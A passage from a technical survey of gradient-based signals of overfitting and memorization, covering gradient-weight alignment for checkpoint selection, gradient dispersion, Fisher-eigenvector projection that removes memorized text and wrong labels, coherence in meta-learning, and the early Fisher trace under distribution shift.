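γ_i = (z_y − z_other) / (√2 |h| |W|)

where z_y is the logit of the example's label, h is the layer's input and W its weight matrix. This is a normalized margin, the amount by which the labelled class beats the other one. It is positive if the network agrees with the label and negative if it does not. GWA is therefore closer to a measure of how comfortably the network classifies its training examples than to coherence.

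The online estimate needs no extra pass through the network:

1. When an example comes up in a batch, take h and the predicted probabilities π from the ordinary forward pass.
2. The gradient of the last layer is the outer product of π − y and h, where y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Compute its alignment with the current weights and store it.
3. At the end of the epoch, compute the mean and kurtosis of the stored values.

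The weights change during the epoch, so the estimate combines slightly different versions of the model. On CIFAR-10, it still correlated almost perfectly with the exact calculation. On ImageNet, computing it added about 2.5 seconds per epoch, while a single pass over a 1% validation set took 16 seconds.

Hölzl and colleagues then chose the checkpoint with the highest GWA, ignoring the first 10% of training. The table shows average test accuracy over three runs. In the first three columns of results, GWA has the advantage of training on all the data. In the last column, both methods train on the same 90% of the data, which removes this advantage.

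| Network and data | 10% validation set | 1% validation set | GWA | GWA minus 10% set, equal training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.10% | 79.99% | 81.57% | −0.12 points |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 75.23% | 74.75% | 75.70% | −0.27 points |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 73.01% | 73.46% | 73.28% | −0.21 points |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86% | 90.62% | 89.73% | −0.22 points |
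| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 82.30% | 83.01% | 82.55% | −0.35 points |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24% | 71.60% | 71.25% | −0.09 points |

Including two more experiments with 9% wrong labels, GWA beat the 10% validation set in seven of eight comparisons and the 1% set in four. With equal training data, the 10% set did better in all eight. GWA's advantage therefore comes from the extra training examples, and its choice of checkpoint is slightly worse. The difference is small enough that GWA could still be a good option when labels are scarce. But picking the checkpoint with the highest GWA requires finishing the run, so although these experiments show that GWA can select a checkpoint, they don't show that it can save compute by stopping early.

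### Noisy labels and changes of shape

GWA is most informative when some labels are wrong. As the network overfitted CIFAR-10 with 40% human labelling errors, GWA's rank correlation was 0.97 with validation accuracy but only 0.56 with training accuracy. Gradient size followed training accuracy instead. Mislabelled images tended to have negative alignments and were easiest to tell apart from correctly labelled ones near the best time to stop training. Later, as the network fitted them, their alignments moved back towards zero.

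When all the labels were random, GWA rose sharply as the network memorized them, then declined. The margin formula explains the rise, since fitting any label, right or wrong, makes its margin positive. A rising GWA is therefore not evidence of generalization, and picking the checkpoint with the highest GWA would select one even when the labels contain no pattern to learn.

The kurtosis term can also dominate the result. With a mean alignment of 0.1, GWA is 0.083 if κ is 0, 0.5 if κ is −1, and −1 if κ is −1.3. Hölzl and colleagues chose the constant 1.2 because a uniform distribution has a κ of −1.2, and they did not expect κ to get that low in practice. But κ is even lower for two well-separated clusters, and Hölzl and colleagues report that the alignments sometimes split into two groups late in training. They recommend looking at the whole distribution of alignments.

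During fine-tuning, GWA started high because the pretrained features were already useful, then dipped before rising again, so Hölzl and colleagues changed their rule to look for the maximum only after the dip. With this change, a vision transformer reached 73.73% on iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of plant and animal species, compared with 72.87% using a 10% validation set and 73.65% using a 1% set. They wrote the new rule after seeing the dip, so the rule still needs to be tested on new runs.

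### The dispersion of normalized gradients

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, study fine-tuning with a measure of where each example's gradient falls. They take the absolute value of every entry of g_i and divide by the sum of those values, which gives a vector q_i whose entries add up to 1. The dispersion is the average squared distance of these vectors from their mean, q̄:

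dispersion = (1/N) Σ_i |q_i − q̄|²

In the "real" four-example dataset, each q_i is ½ on its private weight and ½ on the shared one, and the dispersion is 0.1875. In the "random" dataset, each q_i is 1 on its private weight, and the dispersion is 0.75. Dispersion differs from coherence because it doesn't depend on the signs of the gradients, so two examples with exactly opposite gradients have a dispersion of 0.

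According to Li and colleagues, early training uses features that many examples share. Once these features have provided most of the loss reduction they can, the remaining loss can fall only through features that help few examples, so the gradients spread over different parameters. If a share λ of every q_i comes from private features, the dispersion is λ² times that of the private parts alone. For the "real" dataset this gives (½)² × 0.75 = 0.1875, the expected value.

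However, λ does not grow in that dataset. The prediction error scales every entry of an example's gradient equally, so it cancels in q_i, and the dispersion stays at 0.1875 while the generalization gap grows from 0 to 0.02. Dispersion also stays constant for any binary classifier in the kernel regime, where the output's sensitivity to each parameter is fixed. Dispersion can therefore track overfitting only if training changes the network's features.

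For the language experiments, Li and colleagues fix 128 training examples and run a separate backward pass for each one at every checkpoint. They record gradients only for certain layers in the last few blocks. For each language model, they choose the number of blocks for which dispersion was most strongly linked to the held-out gap in short pilot runs on one task. This choice requires held-out labels, though measuring dispersion afterward does not.

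### Synthetic features and real fine-tuning

In their most controlled experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network on synthetic examples. Each example combined features of its class, features shared within groups of different sizes, and a private feature that no other example had. The table shows how the final gap between training and validation accuracy depended on the weight of the private feature.

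| Private share | Final accuracy gap | Mean correlation of dispersion with the gap within a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.185 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.331 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.527 | 0.97 |

The gap grew, as expected, because private features cannot help on validation examples. Dispersion rose with the gap in all 15 runs, which is the more useful result.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned three language models, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B, on six classification tasks for ten epochs, with five runs for each pairing of model and task. Both dispersion and the generalization gap tend to rise over time, so they also removed time trends and compared changes over one epoch.

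| Comparison of dispersion with the accuracy gap | Mean correlation | Positive runs out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.84 | 90 |
| After removing a linear trend | 0.77 | 89 |
| After removing a quadratic trend | 0.47 | 82 |
| After removing a logarithmic trend | 0.44 | 79 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.59 | 85 |

The epoch number alone had a correlation of 0.69 with the gap, so simply counting epochs would give much of the original 0.84. The one-epoch changes are better evidence, and the association also holds among examples of the same class. The one-epoch correlation was weakest for Qwen3 on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, where it averaged 0.11. In 20 further runs with a ResNet-18 on four image datasets, the correlation was positive every time but averaged only 0.41.

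Dispersion tracks the gap in cross-entropy less reliably. For Qwen3 on SST-2, a sentiment task, their mean correlation was 0.06. In the synthetic experiment, the mean correlation was −0.15 after a linear trend was removed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's growing confidence, which affects the loss but not the accuracy.

### Making the gradients more alike

To test whether these differences between examples matter, Li and colleagues altered the gradients in the synthetic experiment. They kept the sign of every entry but replaced its size with the average size over the batch, or with a mixture of the original size and that average. Each altered run lasted 150 steps and started from the same state as an unaltered run.

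| Training accuracy when the change began | Median effect of full averaging on the accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| At initialization | −0.53 points |
| 50% | −3.65 points |
| 75% | −7.30 points |
| 87.5% | −11.79 points |
| 93.75% | −4.91 points |

The effect was small at the start and larger once the network had fitted most of its data, as the explanation predicts. In five runs altered from 75% training accuracy onwards, the gap shrank every time, by 4.5 points on average, but only because training accuracy fell by more (5.4 points) than validation accuracy (1.0 points). Averaging the gradient sizes mainly made the network fit its training set less well, much as the Fisher penalty and median gradients did in earlier experiments.

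### Decay across simulated time

The "temporal decay of gradient coherence" in the full title of *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues, 2026) is a decay over time in a simulated fluid, not over the course of training. The models in the study are autoregressive, but they are not language models. They predict the next state of the flow from the current one and can then take their own prediction as input.

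Amarel and colleagues trained a UNet and a vision transformer on the first 16 steps of simulated flows. On test data, they measured how much a parameter update based on one time step would affect predictions at another. The influence was strong for nearby steps and fell rapidly as the time between them grew. It was nearly absent between flows with different types of starting condition. The equations of motion are the same at every step and for every starting condition, so Amarel and colleagues conclude that the networks interpolate between similar states instead of learning a general law.

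The measure may exaggerate the decay. It multiplies gradients by the inverse of a matrix built from the sensitivities of all the outputs in the batch, much as the natural gradient uses F⁻¹. Suppose a batch has two outputs with gradients (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their cosine is 0.5, but their mutual influence after this rescaling is zero. The same happens whenever the output gradients are linearly independent, which is possible here because the networks have 5 and 13 million parameters and a batch has about 3 million output values. Regularizing the inverse weakens the effect, but a comparison with ordinary cosines would make the conclusion more convincing. The study also doesn't relate the decay to the generalization gap during training, so it provides no stopping signal.

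### From a correlation to a stopping decision

Researchers calculate the within-run correlations after the run ends, when they know the full range of the measure, so the correlations are not forecasts. Someone watching a run has to decide, without knowing that range, whether the latest rise is large enough to matter. Li and colleagues do not propose a threshold for dispersion or test it as a stopping rule.

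Validation accuracy can keep improving while the generalization gap grows, so a growing gap is not necessarily a reason to stop training. In the synthetic experiment, validation loss reached its minimum between epochs 6 and 11, then rose from 0.90 to 2.56 by epoch 25, while validation accuracy improved from 58.7% to 64.3%. More than half of the growth in the accuracy gap came after the loss minimum, so stopping as soon as dispersion indicated a widening gap would have sacrificed some accuracy. Stopping then would have made sense only for a user who needs well-calibrated probabilities.

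Comparing levels between runs is even harder, and a threshold that works for one model may be wrong for another. In the synthetic experiment, the median final dispersion was 0.0000045 with a private share of 0.3 and 0.0000040 with a share of 0.5, although the generalization gap was almost twice as large at 0.5. GWA tends to be smaller for networks with a wider last layer, and Hölzl and colleagues suggest projecting the layer's inputs to a common size before comparing architectures. Gradient disparity depends on the batch size, and Forouzesh and Thiran divide it by a function of the parameter count when they compare networks of different widths.

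### When to use a validation set

If a few thousand labelled examples can be spared, a validation set is the better choice. It works with any optimizer and gives values that are comparable across models. A user can also choose the stopping epoch on the validation set and then retrain on all the data, so that no examples are lost to validation. Hölzl and colleagues did not compare GWA with this approach. Retraining roughly doubles the compute, which may be too much for large models, but for these a 1% validation set is often big enough and leaves nearly all the data for training.

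A validation set can still be useful when its labels are noisy. If half the labels in a ten-class validation set are random, a network with a true accuracy of 80% will score about 45% on it, and one with 70% will score about 40%. The better network still scores higher, although the smaller difference takes more examples to detect. Validation loss is less robust than accuracy because a confident network has a very high loss on a wrong label. Systematic labelling errors are worse for both accuracy and loss, because a network can learn the errors and score well by repeating them.

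The gradient measures are most useful when the dataset has only a few hundred examples, as with the tumour data, or when labels are so expensive that holding any back would noticeably weaken the model. GWA is the easiest to add to a classifier, since it adds almost no computation and also flags possible labelling errors. Even then, a few earlier runs on similar data with held-out labels would help show which changes in the signal matter.

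## Separating memorized examples with Fisher eigenvectors

Measures that track overfitting during a run, such as the Fisher trace, reduce the gradients at each checkpoint to one number. The eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix F contain more detail. They are directions in parameter space, and those with large eigenvalues tend to matter for many examples, while those with small eigenvalues tend to matter for only a few. In some networks, deleting the small-eigenvalue directions from the weights removes much of what the network memorized with little harm to the rest.

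### Shared and private directions

F is an average of one matrix per example. Suppose there are 100 training examples, and the predictions for each one depend on two directions in parameter space: a direction s that all the examples share, and a private direction u_i that affects only example i. If all these directions are perpendicular and have unit strength, example i's own matrix is ssᵀ + u_iu_iᵀ, and

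F = ssᵀ + (1/100) Σ u_iu_iᵀ

The shared direction is in all 100 matrices, so its eigenvalue in their average, F, is 1. Each private direction is in only one matrix, so its eigenvalue is 0.01. The trace is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. It would also be 2 if every example had two private directions and no shared one, but all 200 nonzero eigenvalues of F would then be 0.01.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses this averaging argument to explain why the directions that store memorized examples are flat on average over the dataset, even though the loss on a single memorized example is often sharply curved. In the toy case, u_i has an eigenvalue of 1 in example i's own matrix and 0.01 in F.

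The idea has a precedent in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Oymak, Fabian and colleagues, 2019), which splits the derivatives of a network's outputs into a few strong directions and many weak ones. In the paper's experiments, most of the label information fell on the strong directions, where learning was fast, and label noise fell on the weak ones.

The argument assumes that private directions are not much stronger than shared ones. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found that mislabelled examples had gradients about ten times as large as correctly labelled ones while a small ResNet was learning CIFAR-10. Those gradients were computed with the assigned labels, so they belong to C, not F. But if a private direction in F were ten times as strong, its eigenvalue would be 100 times as large. In the toy case, that would make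 it equal to the shared eigenvalue, but with 50,000 examples it would be only 0.002.

### The projection procedure

1. Choose a layer of the trained network and a set of inputs, and compute that layer's F.
2. Find the eigenvectors v_j of F and sort them by eigenvalue.
3. Keep the top k, and replace the layer's weight vector w with its projection onto them, Σ (v_j·w)v_j. Leave the other layers unchanged.
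4. Re-estimate the stored averages in any batch normalization layers.
5. Measure accuracy separately on held-out examples, ordinary training examples and memorized ones. Repeat for other values of k.

In the "real" four-example dataset, projecting the weights onto the top eigenvector of F can undo a wrong label. If the fourth example is mislabelled, the linear model still fits all four labels, with private weights of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and −1.4 and a shared weight of 0.4. The largest eigenvalue of F is 1.25, and the shared entry of its eigenvector is four times each private entry. Projecting onto that eigenvector changes every private weight to 0.1 and leaves the shared weight at 0.4. The mislabelled example's output moves from 1 in favour of the wrong label to 0.5 in favour of the right one. The other three outputs shrink from 1 to 0.5 but keep the correct sign, and the held-out output doesn't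 change.

### Memorized text and wrong labels in transformers

Merullo and colleagues applied a version of this procedure to OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. They collected 1,000 training passages that the model could recite, meaning it reproduced the next 48 tokens exactly after a 64-token prompt. They used half to choose the settings and half for testing.

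The full F was too large to compute, so Merullo and colleagues estimated it with K-FAC from about 20 million tokens. Each K-FAC eigenvector combines one eigenvector of the layer's inputs with one of its output gradients, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. They kept the combinations with the largest eigenvalues until these eigenvalues made up 60% of the sum of all eigenvalues, and deleted the rest. They edited three late MLP layers, which process each token separately.

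The table compares this edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorized passages to learn which parameters to switch off. Singular value decomposition (SVD) removes the weakest components of a weight matrix without using gradients. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
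|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

No method used the quotations for tuning, so K-FAC's large advantage over BalancedSubnet on them suggests that K-FAC removes memorized text in general. But SVD did about as well at a slightly lower perplexity, so the result is weak evidence that the Fisher directions are necessary. K-FAC had a clearer advantage over SVD in a 1-billion-parameter model, which reproduced 27.7% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after SVD.

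The evidence for the Fisher directions is stronger in a vision transformer. Merullo and colleagues trained the model on ImageNet with 10% random labels, then edited its first and last MLP layers.

| Edit | Random labels reproduced | True labels recovered on those images | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

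The same architecture reached 77.2% when trained without label noise, so the K-FAC edit recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy without retraining.

### Noise images in a ResNet

Bernstein and colleagues avoided the K-FAC approximation by computing each layer's F exactly in a smaller network, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They added 500 images of random pixels with random class labels to the training set and trained the network until it classified every training image correctly.

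Keeping about 45 eigenvectors in the first layer preserved nearly all of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 training and test images, while accuracy on the noise images was about 30% or less. A standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights in that layer, so this is roughly a tenth of the directions. Guessing would give 10%, so the projection did not remove everything the network had memorized about the noise images.

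The last layer showed no such separation. Accuracy on noise images and photographs rose together as k increased, and about 5% of the directions were enough for nearly all correct predictions. Papyan's link between the largest eigenvalues and class averages suggests an explanation. If earlier layers already map a noise image labelled "cat" to the features of a cat, the last layer can classify it using the same directions it uses for real cats.

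An experiment by Maini and colleagues fits this explanation. They reset one layer of a trained network at a time, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled examples only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled examples their wrong labels, so the information needed to reproduce those labels must have been in other layers. In text classification, *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) also finds that early layers tend to matter more for memorization, but that the most important layers vary with the task. Anyone using the projection therefore has to try several layers.

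### Wrong labels and the choice of inputs

In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels. When they computed F from only the correctly labelled images, projecting either the first layer or a late convolutional layer reduced memorization more than it reduced ordinary accuracy. The network also recovered the true labels of many mislabelled images. When F included the mislabelled images, projecting the first layer still separated memorization from ordinary accuracy, but the separation in the late layer was weaker. Projecting all layers together worked only when F excluded the mislabelled images.

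This limits the method's practical value, because someone who already knows which labels are wrong could retrain without them. However, F doesn't require true labels, so fresh unlabelled images might work as well as clean training images. Bernstein and colleagues did not test this.

Computing F from a small sample of training inputs may also help. In the toy case, if F is computed from 10 of the 100 examples, the private directions of those 10 examples have eigenvalues of 0.1, but the other 90 private directions have eigenvalues of zero and are easy to remove. For their vision transformer, Merullo and colleagues used 10,000 of ImageNet's more than a million training images, so their sample included few of the images the model had memorized. That may be one reason their edit worked so well despite the label noise.

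### How many examples contribute to an eigenvector

If F_i is example i's own matrix, its contribution to eigenvector v is c_i = vᵀF_iv. Bernstein and colleagues summarize the contributions of n examples with the participation ratio:

Ψ = (Σ c_i)² / (n Σ c_i²)

Ψ is 1 if all examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. In the toy case, it is 1 for the shared direction and 0.01 for each private one.

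In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Photographs dominated the top eigenvectors, and noise images contributed mostly to the bottom ones, as expected from the averaging argument. In the network trained with wrong labels, though, correctly labelled and mislabelled images contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum.

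Participation ratios cannot reliably identify wrong labels, even where projection works. A mislabelled photograph has the same edges and textures as any other, so the network's predictions for it can be sensitive to the same weights. Maini and colleagues found that the average gradients of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples pointed in nearly opposite directions, but g and −g have the same outer product. In the four-example dataset, the mislabelled example contributes exactly as much to the top eigenvector as the others do, even though projecting onto that eigenvector corrects its label.

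Bernstein and colleagues also tried to delete single examples by removing the top eigenvectors of F_i. For one noise image, removing all nine eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues lowered accuracy on the whole noise set from 100% to 75.6%, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The noise images seem to share directions, unlike the examples in the toy case, which had private ones. Removing nine eigenvectors for one mislabelled photograph had almost no effect on the other mislabelled photographs, which kept their wrong labels 99.8% of the time.

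### Memorized tasks

A network can also memorize the tasks behind its training examples. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small three-block transformer on sequences of pairs (x, y), where y = w·x and the hidden vector w defines the task. To predict the last y, the model has to infer w from the earlier pairs in the sequence. With only a few training tasks, its predictions on new tasks first improved, then got worse as it memorized the training tasks.

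Projecting the MLP layer in the second block onto its top k eigenvectors improved predictions on new tasks and worsened them on training tasks. This closed about half the gap between the finished model and the best early-stopped one. Projecting any other attention or MLP layer worsened predictions on both kinds of task, so finding the useful layer and the right k required testing on new tasks.

### Losing rare but useful features

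An eigenvalue measures how strongly predictions depend on a direction, averaged over examples, but not whether that dependence is useful. In the toy case, a direction shared by two of the 100 examples has an eigenvalue of 0.02, only slightly above the 0.01 of a direction private to one example. A cut-off that removes memorized examples can easily remove rare skills too, as happened with the edited OLMo-2 model.

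| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy changed by only a few points on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original model on the names of companies' chief executives. On one arithmetic problem, the edited model produced the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorized its arithmetic or used precise calculations that depend on rarely used directions.

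Rare examples also matter for image classification. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) defines memorization as the increase in the probability of labelling an example correctly when that example is in the training set. About 32% of ImageNet training images had an estimated score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random set. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test images that each depended strongly on exactly one training image. According to the theory they were testing, useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from mislabelled ones, so no cut-off could keep all the useful examples and remove all the errors.

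Bernstein and colleagues calculate the trade-off in a linear model with r informative features and d "barcode" features. The barcode features are random numbers with a variance of 1, unrelated to the true labels, but the model can use them to fit label noise. With n training examples and label noise of total variance σ², deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the expected squared error by

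σ² d/(n − r − d − 1)

For 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcode features, the reduction is about 11% of σ², assuming one can delete only the barcode features. In a finite sample, an informative feature separates from the barcode features in the spectrum only if its variance is above 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is 1.32 here. Below that, each eigenvector mixes signal and noise. Keeping every direction is then best when few labels are wrong, but an intermediate k gives the lowest error when more are wrong.

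Small-eigenvalue directions also matter for learning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that the training loss stopped falling when updates were restricted to the top Hessian eigenvectors, but fell as usual when they were restricted to the remaining directions. Low curvature alone is therefore not enough to identify a direction as memorization.

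*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from Goodfire, the AI company where Merullo and colleagues work, acknowledges that the edit can also remove useful abilities and suggests training them back in afterwards. This may be difficult in small models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) proposes that updates from frequent tasks undo what a small model learns about a rare task before that task appears again.

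### Comparing training runs

Projection helps diagnose a finished network, but it does not give a score for ranking runs. Its results depend on the layer, the inputs used for F and the choice of k, and checking them requires known memorized examples. Training settings also affect the spectrum. In the vision transformers, higher weight decay generally produced a sharper separation between memorized and ordinary images. Merullo and colleagues did not test whether a sharper separation predicts higher held-out accuracy.

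The computation is also too slow for routine monitoring. Bernstein and colleagues' projection experiments took about 12 hours on a GPU for each ResNet-20, while training each network took one or two hours.

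## Predicting transfer to new tasks and data distributions

Most tests so far used held-out data from the training distribution, where a validation set is hard to beat as a predictor of generalization. That validation set is a weaker guide to a new task or a shifted distribution. The inner product of gradients still applies there, because a small step on data from A changes the loss on data from B in proportion to g_A·g_B, whatever A and B are. But computing g_B requires labelled data from B. Without it, a user can only compare the gradients of the training tasks and hope that their agreement extends to new tasks.

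### Meta-learning and MAML

Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. In a "5-way 1-shot" task, for example, the model gets one labelled image from each of five classes and must classify other images from those classes. The test tasks use classes that never appeared in training.

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for starting parameters θ that adapt well:

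1. Sample a batch of training tasks. For each task i, start from θ and take a few gradient steps on its labelled examples (the support set) to reach adapted parameters θ_i.
2. Measure the loss of each θ_i on other examples from the same task.
3. Change θ to lower the average of these losses.

The last step involves second derivatives because θ affects the loss through the gradient steps in between. First-Order MAML leaves them out to reduce computation.

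### Coherence between tasks

Guiroy, Verma and Pal (2019), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, tested whether accuracy on new tasks is higher when those tasks move the parameters in similar directions. They used two measures, each averaged over pairs of test tasks:

- **Path coherence:** the cosine between the adaptation paths θ_i − θ and θ_j − θ.
- **Gradient coherence:** the inner product g_i·g_j of the two tasks' gradients at the shared starting point θ.

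High gradient coherence does not guarantee a good starting point. Suppose two tasks share one parameter and have losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)². At θ = 0, halfway between the two minima, the gradients are −1 and 1, so their cosine is −1. At θ = −3, the gradients are −4 and −2, and their cosine is 1 because both tasks need a larger θ. If each task then takes one separate gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, the average loss is 0.405 starting from θ = 0 and 4.05 starting from θ = −3. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether coherence should rise with accuracy.

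Guiroy and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on Omniglot, which has 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 examples each, and MiniImagenet, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They ran each setting five times and measured path coherence on 500 test tasks after every epoch. Path coherence followed accuracy on new tasks clearly in most settings and less regularly in others. Gradient coherence, which they measured in networks that adapt in a single step, followed accuracy in every setting. They also trained networks on all the training classes in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned them on each test task. These networks had almost orthogonal adaptation paths and much lower accuracy.

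Larger gradients increase the inner product and, at a fixed learning rate, the length of the adaptation step, so gradient coherence may partly measure how far one step moves the network. With five adaptation steps, however, the average distance kept growing throughout MAML training and did not reflect accuracy, so distance alone was a poor predictor.

Both measures need labelled examples from new tasks, but only those in the support sets. A 1-shot support set has no images left over for measuring accuracy, so in this case a gradient measure could provide information that a user cannot get more directly.

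Flatness also failed to predict accuracy on new tasks. Guiroy and colleagues trained First-Order MAML on 5-way 1-shot MiniImagenet for an extra 100 epochs, until accuracy on new tasks was falling. The adapted solutions kept getting flatter, as measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue averaged over 60 test tasks, and the loss on the support sets kept falling. Path coherence still correlated with accuracy in this setting.

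They then added a term to MAML that turns each task's adaptation path towards the average direction for its batch. This raised accuracy on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot from 94.05% to 95.38%, averaged over five runs with 600 test tasks each, which removes about 22% of the errors. They report the result only for that setting, so it is modest evidence that coherence itself helps.

### From gradients to activations

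In *Neural Coherence*, Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025) write that the inner product between task gradients "did not always reflect generalization" once they tried more settings. They replaced gradients with the activations of the network's last feature layer, and the mean inner product between these activations correlated with accuracy in more settings. But the correlation was strongly negative in a ResNet-18, and the best statistic or layer changed with other algorithms and datasets.

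They therefore gave up on a single statistic with a fixed meaning. Their current method uses the activations to choose a checkpoint from a finished training run:

1. At every saved checkpoint, run the network on validation images from the source data and on a few unlabelled images from the target task.
2. Summarize each layer's activations with four statistics, based on their means, squares and products.
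3. For each layer, find the checkpoint that best separates a period in which a statistic moves the same way on source and target data from a period in which it moves in opposite ways.
4. Average these checkpoints over the layers, with more weight on layers where the later divergence is strong.

Neural Coherence compares activations on the source and target data across checkpoints. Despite its name, it doesn't use gradients. Suppose an activation statistic goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 over seven checkpoints on the source data and 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 on the target data. The two sequences are perfectly correlated up to the fourth checkpoint and perfectly anticorrelated from there on, so the method picks the fourth.

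The table gives target accuracy for ConvNeXt-Large, an image classifier with about 200 million parameters, after training on ImageNet. The researchers tested the network unchanged on the first four targets. For the other four, they trained a new classifier on its frozen features.

| Target data | Checkpoint with best source validation | Neural Coherence, 5 unlabelled images | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
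| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.75% | 36.34% | 37.72% |
| ImageNet-R | 34.08% | 34.32% | 35.32% |
| ImageNet-A | 14.58% | 14.45% | 14.58% |
| ObjectNet | 36.55% | 36.51% | 36.55% |
| Food-101 | 41.72% | 43.80% | 44.45% |
| iNaturalist | 19.46% | 21.13% | 21.40% |
| PlantNet-300K | 35.08% | 35.08% | 35.08% |
| EuroSAT | 74.87% | 74.53% | 74.87% |

Neural Coherence gained up to two points of accuracy on targets where an earlier checkpoint was better, and lost at most 0.34 points on targets where source validation already made the best choice. The second group is an important control because always stopping early would have lost accuracy there. The method assumes that the best checkpoint for the target never comes after the best one for the source, which was true of all eight targets.

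Guiroy and colleagues also found that using one unlabelled target image selected better checkpoints than using accuracy on 20 labelled ones. This is a weak baseline, since accuracy on 20 images can only change in steps of five percentage points and the checkpoints often differ by less. In few-shot tests with three meta-learning algorithms, the method closed 47.8% of the gap between source validation and the best checkpoint. For MAML, average accuracy rose from 39.01% to 40.51%, compared with 41.11% for the best checkpoints.

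Another experiment used the method to choose among four pretraining datasets, but the reported figures seem inconsistent. With MiniImagenet as the target, the method reportedly finds the best dataset 88% of the time. That dataset gives 46.1% accuracy, so the average accuracy should be at least 0.88 × 46.1 = 40.6%, but the reported average is 35.5%.

### The early Fisher trace under distribution shift

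Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied the Fisher trace early in training when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and tested it on corrupted images. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer on one image style and tested it on others, and fine-tuned a multilingual language model in English and tested it in other languages.

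Gradual unfreezing changes early training by starting with only the top block of layers and adding the next block down every k steps. At the best value of k, it raised accuracy by 30.63 points on corrupted MNIST, 3.25 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 4.30 on Office-Home, a set of images in four styles. When k was too large, accuracy fell on both ordinary and shifted data.

Jastrzębski and colleagues had linked a low Fisher trace early in training to higher accuracy within one distribution. Liu and Gurevych saw the reverse on shifted data when they trained models from scratch. Gradual unfreezing raised the early trace and two measures of sharpness, and accuracy on corrupted images improved, for example by 19.62 points on MNIST with k = 250.

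The trace may be higher partly because it is divided by the number of trainable parameters, so freezing layers can change the result even if the network stays the same. If 100 parameters in the top layer have Fisher entries of 1 and 900 others have entries of 0.1, the average is 0.19 when all are trainable and 1 when only the top layer is. But the sharpness measures, which are not divided this way, also rose, so the finding probably doesn't depend on this division.

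In the pretrained vision transformer, the trace and the sharpness measures behaved inconsistently at first. Liu and Gurevych conclude that these measures may not directly indicate accuracy on shifted data. This agrees with Andriushchenko and colleagues' finding that flatter CLIP models did worse under shift.

The trace was more useful for timing. It changes rapidly early in training and then settles, and Liu and Gurevych set k to roughly the step where it settles. The table compares the results with standard training. The last two rows are averages over languages other than English.

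| Shifted test data | Standard training | Unfreezing timed by the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted MNIST | 33.36% | 54.12% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 72.36% | 73.56% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 45.10% | 45.82% |
| DomainNet, other image styles | 35.34% | 37.86% |
| XQuAD, question answering (F1 score) | 68.72 | 70.70 |
| XNLI, sentence inference | 71.84% | 72.49% |

Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 0.3 points or less in the three runs from scratch. The table mostly shows the benefit of gradual unfreezing, whatever the timing. To isolate the effect of timing, Liu and Gurevych compared their choice of k with ten random values per dataset. Values chosen using the trace beat the random ones in 83% of comparisons for training from scratch, 90% for DomainNet and 80% for the language tasks. Values chosen using sharpness did so in 60% of comparisons for training from scratch. Random values are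 fairly easy to beat, because very large ones consistently hurt performance.

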